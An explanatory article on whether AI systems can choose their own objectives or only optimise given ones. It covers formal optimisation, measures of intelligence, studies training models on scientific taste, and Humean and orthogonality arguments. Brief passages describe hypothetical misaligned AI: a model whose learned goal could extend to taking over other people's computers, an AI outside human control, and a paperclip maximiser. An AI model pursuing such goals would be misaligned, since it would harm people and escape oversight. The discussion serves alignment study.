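# Pursuing a given objective and choosing one: whether goal-setting is an ability AI systems lack

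## What separates optimising an objective from setting one

In artificial intelligence (AI), an objective is a standard for scoring outcomes, such as a reward in a game, a mark on a test or an instruction from a user. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or outputs that score best on an objective. Goal-setting is deciding which objective to pursue. It includes making a vague aim precise and dropping an aim that no longer seems worth the effort.

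People set and pursue objectives all day and rarely notice where one activity stops and the other starts. The difference is easier to see in AI systems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own Claude models, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal. Researchers disagree about the nature of this gap. Some think that choosing goals is a skill the systems have yet to learn, or that the gap results from how engineers build optimisers. Others think it has nothing to do with intelligence, or that the real issue is who is entitled to decide.

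### The objective is an input

Write $U$ for the objective, a function that gives every possible course of events $h$ a number, higher for better. Write $\pi$ for a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the system does next given everything it has observed so far, and $\mu$ for the environment, which fixes how likely each result is. Optimising then means finding

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(h) \mid \pi, \mu\,\right]$$

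In words, the task is to find a policy whose average score, weighting each course of events by its probability, is at least as high as that of any other policy. Real systems only approximate this, but they all take the possible policies, the environment (or the system's beliefs about it) and $U$ as inputs and produce a policy, without solving for $U$.

One could try to turn $U$ into an output. Suppose engineers give a system two candidate objectives, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and leave the choice to it. To search for the better one, the system needs some score for comparing them. Call that score $V$. But now $V$ is the objective, and picking between $U_1$ and $U_2$ is just one more action in its service. Using $U_1$ itself as the judge doesn't help either. If $\pi_1$ is the best policy for $U_1$ and $\pi_2$ the best for $U_2$, then

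$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_1 \mid \pi_2\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[U_1 \mid \pi_1\right]$$

so a system that scores the switch by $U_1$ has no reason to make it, apart from odd cases where merely having an objective has effects of its own (somebody pays the system to adopt $U_2$, say).

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. A player tosses two 50-cent coins and, before they settle, guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins favour heads, a good player will notice after some rounds and adjust, since guessing two becomes the better policy once each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time. This adjustment comes from learning about the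 environment, which optimisers can do extremely well.

If the coins are fair but a correct guess of two heads pays three dollars, guessing two earns 75 cents a round on average, against 50 for guessing one, so the best policy changes again. The player has learned nothing about the coins this time. The policy changes because whoever runs the game changed what counts as winning.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this way of building machines, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest, the "standard model". He traces it from Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means" to von Neumann and Morgenstern's twentieth-century proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. People give a route-finder a cost function and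 a destination. They give a reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error, a reward function and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work the same way.

Russell objects to the standard model because people are bad at writing goals down, not because machines fail to set them. In his account, a highly competent machine could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective that humans got slightly wrong, without generating any objectives of its own. He proposes instead that the machine be left uncertain about the true objective, so that it has a reason to defer. The objective would still come from people. The machine would have to find out what they prefer, which is different from deciding what is worth preferring.

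Self-driving cars illustrate the standard model. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a planning module that picks a trajectory at every time step. It adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, and takes the trajectory with the lowest total cost. The weights determine, for example, how much passenger discomfort is acceptable to give a cyclist a slightly wider berth. The planner applies this trade-off, but engineers set it by running test scenarios. Wang adds that nobody claims the weights amount to a defensible ethical judgement, and that engineers chose them because they made the car drive acceptably.

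### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

Legg and Hutter built the same division of labour into a formal definition of machine intelligence. They went through definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That immediately raises the question of how the agent knows what the goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one. Explaining it in words would require every agent to understand language, which in 2007 seemed far too much to ask (it is now how most people hand a task to an AI system). So they settled on a reward: a number that arrives with each observation and comes from the environment. The agent's score in an environment $\mu$ is the total reward it can expect there, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$, and its universal intelligence is

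$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments count for more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low $\Upsilon$ because chess is only one of infinitely many environments in the sum, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but isn't a practical test for it.

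Each environment has its own rewards, so summing over environments also means summing over goals. A high $\Upsilon$ therefore requires skill at pursuing almost any goal, but not at choosing one. Legg and Hutter considered an agent that is intelligent in the abstract but has no objective to apply its intelligence to. They set it aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is reasonable for a measure, but anyone who adopts the definition has already excluded the choice of final goals from intelligence, before any argument about whether it belongs there.

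Some of the choices in setting an objective look like technical details. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 per cycle from the start with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much one cares about later reward, and skill at earning reward can't settle that. Legg and Hutter avoid picking a discount rate by assuming that the rewards already reflect the right time preference, which leaves the decision to whoever designs the rewards.

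### Three things people call goal-setting

"Choosing goals" covers at least three activities, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from running them together.

The most modest kind of goal-setting is choosing subgoals under a goal that is already fixed. Legg and Hutter illustrate this too, with a playground slide. An agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. A short-sighted agent rests forever. One that looks two steps ahead adopts "get to the top" as an instrumental goal, meaning one it pursues because it helps to reach another, and climbs. The objective and the facts about the slide determine whether this is a good choice. Optimisers set goals in this sense all the time, and doing it well raises their $\Upsilon$ score.

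Making a vague goal precise is harder to classify. Someone told to "make the website faster" must decide whether that means the typical visit or the slowest one in a hundred, and how much breakage is tolerable. Formally, there is a set of objectives $U$ that would each be a fair reading of the request, and the job is to choose one. Still, there is usually someone to ask, and people can often say afterwards whether the reading was the one they wanted, or would have wanted had they thought about it.

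An agent can also choose a final goal, something to pursue for its own sake. A lawyer who gives up a practice to look after a sick parent, with no further aim, has done this. There is no higher instruction to consult in making such a choice. Philosophers have long argued over whether some other standard could make it right or wrong, and two of the positions below depend on the answer.

Anthropic's report describes how a typical employee's work changes with seniority. A newcomer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, the same person gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention, for example when choosing what the team should build next quarter.

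The three rungs don't match the three kinds of goal-setting one to one, because all of them involve choosing subgoals and none involves choosing a final goal. Fixing the button involves small subgoals (reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, check the repair). The network problem involves many more, plus a little interpretation, since someone has to decide what counts as slow and for whom. Planning the next quarter is also guided by existing aims. The company has customers, revenue and commitments about safety, and a plan that ignored all of them would be a bad plan. The planning is hard because these aims are vague and conflict with each other, and because nobody finds out for months whether the plan was any good. So the top rung mostly involves making vague goals precise and choosing large subgoals under them. When Anthropic reports that Claude still lags at choosing goals, the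 claim is about judgement under a loosely stated aim, and it leaves open whether any machine could, or should, choose a final goal.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. The entity is whoever or whatever sets the goals, and the system is what the entity uses to reach them. The two can overlap to any degree. With the export button, the team is clearly the entity and Claude is the system. When Claude drafts the plan for next quarter and a manager approves it with small changes, Claude is doing some of the entity's work. The paper also includes resetting goals in setting them, and counts an inability to let go of a goal as one way of losing control. An optimiser with a fixed $U$ can drop any subgoal that no longer serves $U$, but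 it has no comparable way to drop $U$ itself.

### What developers trained for and what the system pursues

Using $U$ for a system's only objective, as this section has so far, is too simple for systems that learn. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters so that its outputs score better on some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word or how often a grader accepts its answer. That measure is the training objective, but the finished system may pursue something else, or nothing. An image classifier can label cats very accurately without having anything we would call a goal of labelling cats. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up caring about food, company and status, and many have no interest in descendants.

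Two different goals may also receive the same rewards in training. For example, developers might reward a model whenever it solves a maths problem, in a setting where all it can do is think. A system that aims to solve problems by thinking about them would get the same rewards as one that aims to solve them by any means available, including taking over other people's computers, because neither could reach other computers during training. The developers can't tell from the reward function which of the two they have made.

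The formula at the start describes a current language model's training run fairly well, but the finished model only loosely. What the developers scored, what a user asks for, and what the model's behaviour tends towards may differ.

A system could end up with a goal that nobody gave it without having set that goal itself. If the goal is a by-product of training, neither the system nor anyone else decided on it. Setting a goal involves at least comparing candidates and settling on one. Whether AI systems ever do this depends partly on what one takes an intention to be.

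### Cannot, does not, may not

A system that never sets its own objectives may lack the ability, the disposition, or the permission to do so. These cases can look identical from the outside, because in each one the system waits for instructions.

One poor answer to one prompt is weak evidence that a system can't choose objectives. The same model often does much better with different wording, a few examples or better tools, and a system that was working on something else never tried to choose one. The evidence would be much stronger if a system was explicitly told to choose an objective, had all the background facts and permission it needed, and still chose badly across many wordings and set-ups. It would also have to do well on comparable work where somebody else picked the objective. Good choices need checking too, since a model may recommend a promising research direction only because many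 articles recommended it. One test is to change the facts so that the direction becomes a poor one and see whether the recommendation changes.

Judging whether a system chooses goals well requires an independent way to tell good choices from bad. The objective provides one for subgoals, and the person who asked or later events can provide one for vague aims. It is unclear whether anything provides one for final goals, so an experiment may not be able to test the claim that AI systems are *unable* to choose them well.

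An AI system may also lack an ability either because developers haven't yet managed to train it or because the design rules it out. Failures that shrink with each generation of models suggest the first cause, and failures that persist while other abilities improve suggest the second. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives an extreme example of a design limit. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, has no way to revise its reward function. It also has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, so by that definition the most intelligent possible agent can never reconsider its goal.

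A system that lacked motivation rather than ability would choose well when told to choose, but otherwise wouldn't begin. One test is to leave it running with tools, a budget and no task. If it idles or asks what to do next, even though it has picked sensible projects on request, it doesn't lack the ability. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to measure something related. It defines motivation as the process that initiates, guides and maintains goal-oriented behaviour, and looks for it in models' self-reports, performance and effort. It presumably measures effort separately because a weak result can come from low skill as easily as from low motivation. But the self-reports concern tasks that someone has already given the model, so they are relevant to how it guides and maintains its behaviour, while goal-setting depends mostly on initiating it.

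Evidence that authority is what limits a system lies mainly outside it, in its instructions, its access rights and the rules of the organisation that runs it. If a model with unchanged parameters starts choosing projects competently on the day its operators allow it to, then a lack of permission was holding it back. That result wouldn't show whether the operators *ought* to allow it. Even a perfect record of good choices would be relevant but not decisive, just as good judgement doesn't entitle a stranger to run someone else's household.

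Real cases will often be mixed. A company that wants people to keep the big decisions can write that into its rules and also train its model to hand such decisions back. Training turns the company's view about authority into a disposition of the model, so the model may behave the same way after the rules are lifted. An observer who sees no change might wrongly conclude that the model can't choose.

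Müller and Cannon consider a similar list of things that could stop a superintelligent agent from reflecting on its goals and acting on the result. The agent might be unable to reflect, be disinclined to, reflect without revising its goals, or revise them without acting on the change. They find all four implausible for an agent with human-like general intelligence, since humans do sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly. They leave out permission, reasonably, since the agent they have in mind is already out of human control, but it belongs on the list for the systems that companies run today.

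### Five positions

The main explanations of why AI systems reach goals better than they choose them differ on the cause and on which kind of goal-setting matters.

- Choosing goals is a skill that AI can learn: Anthropic suggests that research taste, the judgement about which problems and results are worth pursuing, "might be just another AI capability" that systems fail at for a time and then get good at.
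- Intelligence is skill at finding means and does not extend to final goals, a view that goes with the orthogonality thesis of Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, on which more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
- General intelligence of the human kind includes the capacity to judge and revise one's own goals, as Müller and Cannon argue, so a system that only ever finds means is missing part of it.
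- The limit comes from the design, because agents built as optimisers can neither recognise nor resolve what Wang calls hard choices, in which neither option is better and yet the two are not equal.
- Setting goals is a matter of authority, and Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, hold that the choice of research questions should stay with accountable people even if an AI would choose correctly, just as a perfect forecast of an election would not replace the vote.

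## The view that choosing goals is a skill AI can learn

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the machine learning researcher Chris Olah treats research taste, or knowing which problems deserve a year of work, as something a person can practise. He thinks it develops slowly because a proper test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. His exercises provide feedback with less work. For example, a researcher can list ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, or, when someone else tries an idea the researcher once had, compare the result with what they expected. This feedback is less reliable than the result of doing the project oneself, but a researcher can get far more of it.

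If people learn this way, a machine presumably could too. A language model is trained on more text than any person has read, and it could learn from decades of verdicts on which papers scientists cited or ignored and which ones editors accepted or rejected. Nobody would have to write down what makes a problem good. Image classifiers learned to recognize cats from labelled examples, even though programmers never managed to write down what makes something a picture of a cat.

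Anthropic also argues from precedent that AI may learn research taste. AI systems used to fail at explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes and solving linguistic riddles, but later became good at all three. The company says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the judgement to choose which problems to work on. In one future it describes, more computing power and data never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and progress requires a new idea, such as a successor to the Transformer, the neural network design behind all the current leading models. It thinks this unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving. Even in that future, AI would be lacking an ability, though one harder to develop than optimists expect.

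### Learning from citations

Two groups put the idea to the test in March 2026. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the verdict. They define the potential impact of a paper $p$ as

$$I(p) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[c_t(p)\right]$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations the paper receives in year $t$ after publication. On this definition a model has good judgement if, given two papers from the same field and period, it can pick the one with the higher $I$. Nobody can observe an infinite future, so in practice the group used the citations that papers had collected so far.

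The model is trained on pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million that appeared up to 2024. The papers in each pair share a subfield and have about the same date, and the more cited one leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. There are 720,341 such pairs, more than four-fifths of them from physics. During training, the model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and picks the paper it thinks is more cited. It receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the citation counts and 0 if it doesn't.

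The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. The group presented each pair twice, with the order reversed, and gave credit only if the model picked the right paper both times. A version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model with 30 billion parameters, rose from 69.7% to 82.7% after training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without that training, scored 81.6%. The difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 is too small to mean much. GPT-5.4's score is more striking, though it may have memorized which papers became famous. The smallest models made large gains, from 5.3% to 61.9% in one case. A model that always picks the first paper scores zero under these rules, so much of that improvement probably came from no longer favoring a paper because of its position.

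Memory can't explain all of the improvement. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than anything in the training pairs, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, and the gains remained when the group kept only papers newer than the underlying model. The model learned something broader than a list of fashionable topics in one field. A version trained only on computer science improved in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, although training on all fields raised that to 81.2%. The fully trained model also got better at predicting which of two submissions to a machine learning conference had received higher review scores, improving from 76.8% to 88.5%.

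But an abstract describes finished work and usually reports the results, which someone choosing a project doesn't have yet. The test is therefore closer to reviewing papers than to choosing problems.

Tong and colleagues also trained a second model to propose ideas, which is closer to goal-setting. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers, it wrote a group of follow-up ideas. The citation-trained judge compared each idea with every other in its group, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three general-purpose language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those it produced before training, and by majority vote preferred the trained version for 81.5% of the test papers. But when the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the trained version still won 73.0% of the time. So most of the improvement didn't depend on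 the citation data. Some of it may just come from the model learning to write ideas that language models like, and nobody ran the experiments it proposed.

### Learning from journals' decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to using citations as a training signal. Citations build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige and on who the authors know, none of which helps with judging an untested idea. They propose using the record of which journals published what instead.

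They took articles from eight social sciences and cut each one down to a short pitch with only the research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. Human experts had sorted the journals into four tiers, and a model had to predict which tier each article came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The group used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce the correct label for each example, without any written reasoning first. Each field had only 2,094 to 5,593 training pitches.

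In management research they also recruited people to do the same task on 120 pitches.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading AI models of March 2026, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote without ties | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote without ties | 41.6% |
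| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

In the other fields, the best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). The group tested GPT-5.5 across all eight fields in May, and it averaged 30.9%.

The comparison with editors shows that a paper's question and framing carry information about where it ends up, and that a model can extract this information better than editors can from experience alone. It doesn't show that the model is the better judge of research, because the editors were working without the methods and results they would normally read, while the model had trained on 4,479 labelled pitches in exactly this format. Each pitch also got only about three expert ratings, so a "majority" was often two people.

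The general-purpose models scored near chance when assigning pitches to tiers, but they could already put ideas in roughly the right order. When Gong and colleagues asked for a choice between two pitches instead of a tier, three of those models picked the one from the higher-tier journal 74% to 79% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 84.3%, up from 76.0% before fine-tuning. The general models mostly lacked information about where the field sets the boundaries between tiers, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier. This supports the view that choosing goals is a learnable skill, because a few thousand examples can teach a model those boundaries.

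But those standards differ by field and change over time. Models trained on management and tested on the other seven fields averaged between 32.4% and 37.9%. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent management pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent data, largely because standards had risen and it put too many pitches in the top tier.

The two studies also got different results from reinforcement learning with written reasoning, which worked for citations but reached only 40.3% on the management pitches. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse. They may be right, but the citation study had about 160 times as many examples and an easier task, and either difference could explain the result.

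Every pitch in the journal study, even in the bottom tier, came from a published article, so the study leaves out ideas that every journal rejected and projects that people wisely gave up. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may also inherit journals' preference for incremental work over novel work. Neither study required a model to commit its own time to a project, or to recognize halfway through that the project was no longer worth finishing.

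### Is a score for good goals just another objective?

A critic can accept all these numbers and still deny that they have anything to do with setting goals. On this view, whatever score $V$ a system uses to choose between objectives is its real objective. $V$ is the citation count in the citation study and the journal's tier in the journal study. People decided to count citations, and the machine found ideas that a judge trained on citations would like. The critic would conclude that the studies demonstrate optimisation again, with an extra step.

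This description is correct, but how much it matters depends on the kind of goal being set. A manager who plans the next quarter also works to a vague standard that came from elsewhere. If a machine served that standard equally well, it would be odd to say it lacked the manager's skill because it hadn't invented the standard. The objection applies fully to final goals, since there is no broader aim for $V$ to stand in for. Defenders of the learnable-skill view would do better to concede this than to look for a cleverer training signal.

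The main reply from people who hold this view is that humans also learn taste from scores they are given. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei recalls that his goal at first was simply to get as many conference acceptances as possible. A student who spends years adjusting to a supervisor's ratings develops some judgement, and people don't usually object that the student has only learned to get high ratings.

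However, Wei later came to think that chasing acceptances had gone too far and had led to some incremental work in 2021. Wei now finds citations alone a bit shallow as a goal and Twitter engagement too driven by hype. One of Olah's exercises is to ask how your own research community's taste has been wrong over the last few years. In a comment included in the same article, another researcher, Christian Szegedy, says that most of his errors came from listening to the criticism of mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, as we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed. People learn from a score and sometimes turn against it later. The citation judge's training discouraged this, because the judge got a reward of zero whenever it preferred an important but neglected paper.

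A defender can answer that Wei presumably wanted to do good research all along, and turned against acceptances because they proved a poor measure of it. Replacing a bad measure of a vague aim with a better one is a way of making the aim precise, and a machine might learn to do this from several imperfect, conflicting signals.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built a system like this. A "student" model scores research proposals on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, using only what was known when each proposal was written. A "teacher" model, which also has access to how the research turned out, rewrites the student's scoring guide where the student went wrong. For example, if unsupported boasts in the proposals had led to high novelty scores, the teacher might change the guide to require more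 evidence for such scores. The system does revise a standard in light of experience. But people chose the six criteria and set up the fixed rubric that produces the reference scores, so a critic can still object that people set the standard that guides the revisions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study agents whose objective covers only part of what their user cares about, in a world with limited resources. Under plausible conditions, optimizing that part far enough makes the user worse off, because doing so takes resources from everything the objective omits. An AI that became extremely good at proposing work with high predicted citations could therefore become a worse guide to what is worth doing.

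One could test for this with papers whose early citations didn't reflect their merit, such as work that people ignored for a decade before it became influential, or famous results that later failed to replicate. If a judge trained on early citations still preferred the work that lasted, it would have learned more than how to predict those citations. The success with conference reviews doesn't show this, since largely the same people review papers and cite them.

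There is also a question about whose taste the machine should learn. Tong and colleagues cite David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Fan and colleagues had seven researchers in quantum algorithms compare pairs of proposals, and some of them reached opposite verdicts on the same pair. Their method models each researcher $u$ with a preference function, in simplified form

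$$U_u = w_u \cdot x + \text{conditional rules}$$

where $x$ lists how far the two proposals differ on the six criteria and $w_u$ is the weight that researcher gives to each. If $U_u$ is positive, the researcher prefers the first proposal. Fifteen comparisons per person were enough for the method to pick up sharply different tastes. So taste seems learnable even one person at a time, which helps the view. But to say that an AI system is *bad* at choosing problems, one needs a standard that isn't just one researcher's weights, and where good researchers disagree about the weights, more data about each of them won't produce one. Anthropic dealt with this in its TASTE benchmark by concentrating on cases where human researchers agree.

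### From checkable to uncheckable judgement

The training studies could work because they took the answers from a record. For many choices that people most want help with, no such record exists, or it can't be trusted. Developers would then have to train a model on choices where they can check its judgement and hope the skill carries over to the others.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why AI might not learn this skill. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, though hardly anyone could define exactly what one looks like. Fuzzy tasks are harder to supervise when human judgement on them is *systematically*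 flawed. The paper places steering a body of research in this group, since it involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and how to divide resources among them.

This distinction weakens the argument from precedent. People can usually tell at once whether someone has explained a joke or solved a riddle, so they can provide a reliable training signal. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that models write well because people could judge the writing and developers trained on those judgements or on similar tasks, rather than because skill at checkable problems transferred to writing. The precedents therefore favour the view that AI can learn any judgement that people can supervise, and choosing a research agenda may not be one of those.

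Training on human approval would remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The alternative is to train on a related task with known answers. For example, if the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is being honest, developers could train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the system learns to predict the results of bad tests. The developers also can't directly measure whether the skill has carried over to the real task, because that would require a reliable way to score the real task, and if they had one, they could have trained on that task directly. Anthropic's observation that every ability it can measure keeps improving is therefore weak evidence that this one will improve too.

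Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* that gives some idea of how uneven transfer can be. They trained copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each, with the same optimiser. They trained one copy on maths problems, with a program checking its answers, and another on open-ended conversation, with rewards from a model of human preferences.

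- On a standard maths test the original model scored 71.6%, the maths-trained copy 79.8% and the conversation-trained copy 79.2%.
- On a test of open-ended conversation, which reports how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a rival's, the figures were 4.3%, 29.9% and 61.2%.

Practice on checkable answers helped with conversation, but less than half as much as practice on conversation itself. More of it may not close the gap, as a similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, from a wider range of subjects, reached only 30.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the conversation-trained copy, because a model of human preferences supplied its rewards and an AI judge standing in for human preferences scored the conversation test. The experiment gives a reason to doubt automatic transfer, but conversation is a fuzzy task that people can supervise fairly well, and the result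 doesn't show how much would carry over to choosing a research agenda, which is further removed from checkable answers.

Scientists have coped with bad judgement mainly by trying things. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues note that this sort of correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to verify, such as psychology. The journal-trained models did best in psychology, at 85.5%, but a model can predict a field's judgements very accurately even when those judgements are wrong.

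Current tests of AI researchers mostly use tasks whose results can be checked. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well models design experiments for a given problem, but not how well they choose problems, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to get closer to testing research that is harder to check. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, and see whether a model supervised only by novices satisfies the experts. They could also give a model the notes and code from a project that finished after the model's training data ends, and compare how it continues the work with what the human team did. Both methods need cases where someone eventually found the answer, so neither can test models on questions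 that nobody has settled.

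## The view that intelligence does not extend to final goals

In a tradition that goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, reasoning can find the means to what people want, but it can't establish what is worth wanting for its own sake. On this view, the choice of a final goal can't be right or wrong in the way that the choice of a research project can, since a project may turn out to have been a waste of time, even if nobody finds out for years. If this view is correct, a system that never questions its final goal lacks no ability, because there is no right answer for it to find.

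### Hume on reason and desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume describes two kinds of reasoning. One works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and the other discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up accounts to learn what sum will settle a debt, and the answer matters only because the merchant already wants to pay. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another won't move someone to act if they care about neither.

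Hume also thinks a desire can't be false, because unlike a belief it doesn't represent how things are. Being angry doesn't represent anything, just as being thirsty or over five feet tall doesn't. A desire can therefore go wrong only through a false belief that accompanies it, either that something exists or that some means will work. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to be delicious stops longing for it when they learn that it isn't. Without such a mistake, it isn't contrary to reason even to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

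People do seem to reason about what to live for, though. The lawyer who gave up a practice to look after a sick parent might have thought about it for months. Hume argued that some desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On his account, thinking could correct the lawyer's beliefs about the parent's illness or what life at home would be like, but the decision to leave also required a desire.

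The modern "Humean" position may not have been Hume's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Hume, strictly speaking, criticises only a false belief, not the choice based on it. A hotel guest might know the building is on fire, intend to live, and know the window is the only way out, yet sit on the windowsill singing. The guest has no false beliefs, so Hume has nothing to criticise. Anyone who wants to measure intelligence would call this a failure, so "Humeans" usually add that people can be better or worse at acting on their goals.

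Christine Korsgaard attacks this addition in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She argues that unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing can require us to take the means to our ends. If she is right, Humeans can't reject reasoning about ends and keep the rules about means. But her argument concerns what people are required to do, so it need not apply to a claim about skill. For example, a chess program finds strong moves whether or not it ought to win in any sense.

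### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as separate from final goals. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He claims that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. The reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess engine's scores for positions, the engine searches just as many moves ahead for ways to lose.

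The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with Hume but doesn't depend on him. Suppose Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people on their own, so that anyone who really understood that cruelty is wrong would feel moved to avoid it. Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could survive:

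- The agent has other desires strong enough to override whatever the belief makes it want.
- An agent can be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of this kind.
- Someone could build a highly intelligent system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

The second looks doubtful at first, since a superintelligent system would presumably learn whatever there is to learn. Bostrom answers that grasping moral facts might require a separate faculty, which an excellent planner could lack.

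Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from rationality. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on future Tuesdays, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his painful operations to fall on Tuesdays.

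Hume holds that a system that never questions its goal lacks no ability. Bostrom makes a weaker claim, allowing that it may lack one, as long as that ability isn't part of intelligence in his sense. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes this option and holds that a system that efficiently pursues a goal it should have questioned has unimpaired intelligence but lacks wisdom. Someone can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still think AI systems lack something important. Müller and Cannon count the missing ability as part of general intelligence, while Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental.

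### The regress of standards

To choose between objectives, a system needs some further standard $V$. Justifying $V$ over a rival takes another standard, $W$, which needs justifying in the same way. If the system stops at $W$, then $W$ is its real final goal, and it didn't choose $W$ by any standard. If the justifications never end, the system never chooses an objective.

The remaining possibility is that a goal supports itself. Häggström imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible (a stock example in this field) and which wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Suppose it makes these forecasts:

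| Standard | If it keeps the paperclip goal | If it adopts the ecosystem goal |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made | 100 | 5 |
| Hectares of ecosystem preserved | 3 | 80 |

Each goal ranks highest by its own standard. The fact that 100 is more than 80 doesn't settle which goal to choose, because the units are arbitrary. Measuring the 80 hectares in square metres would give 800,000 without changing the choice.

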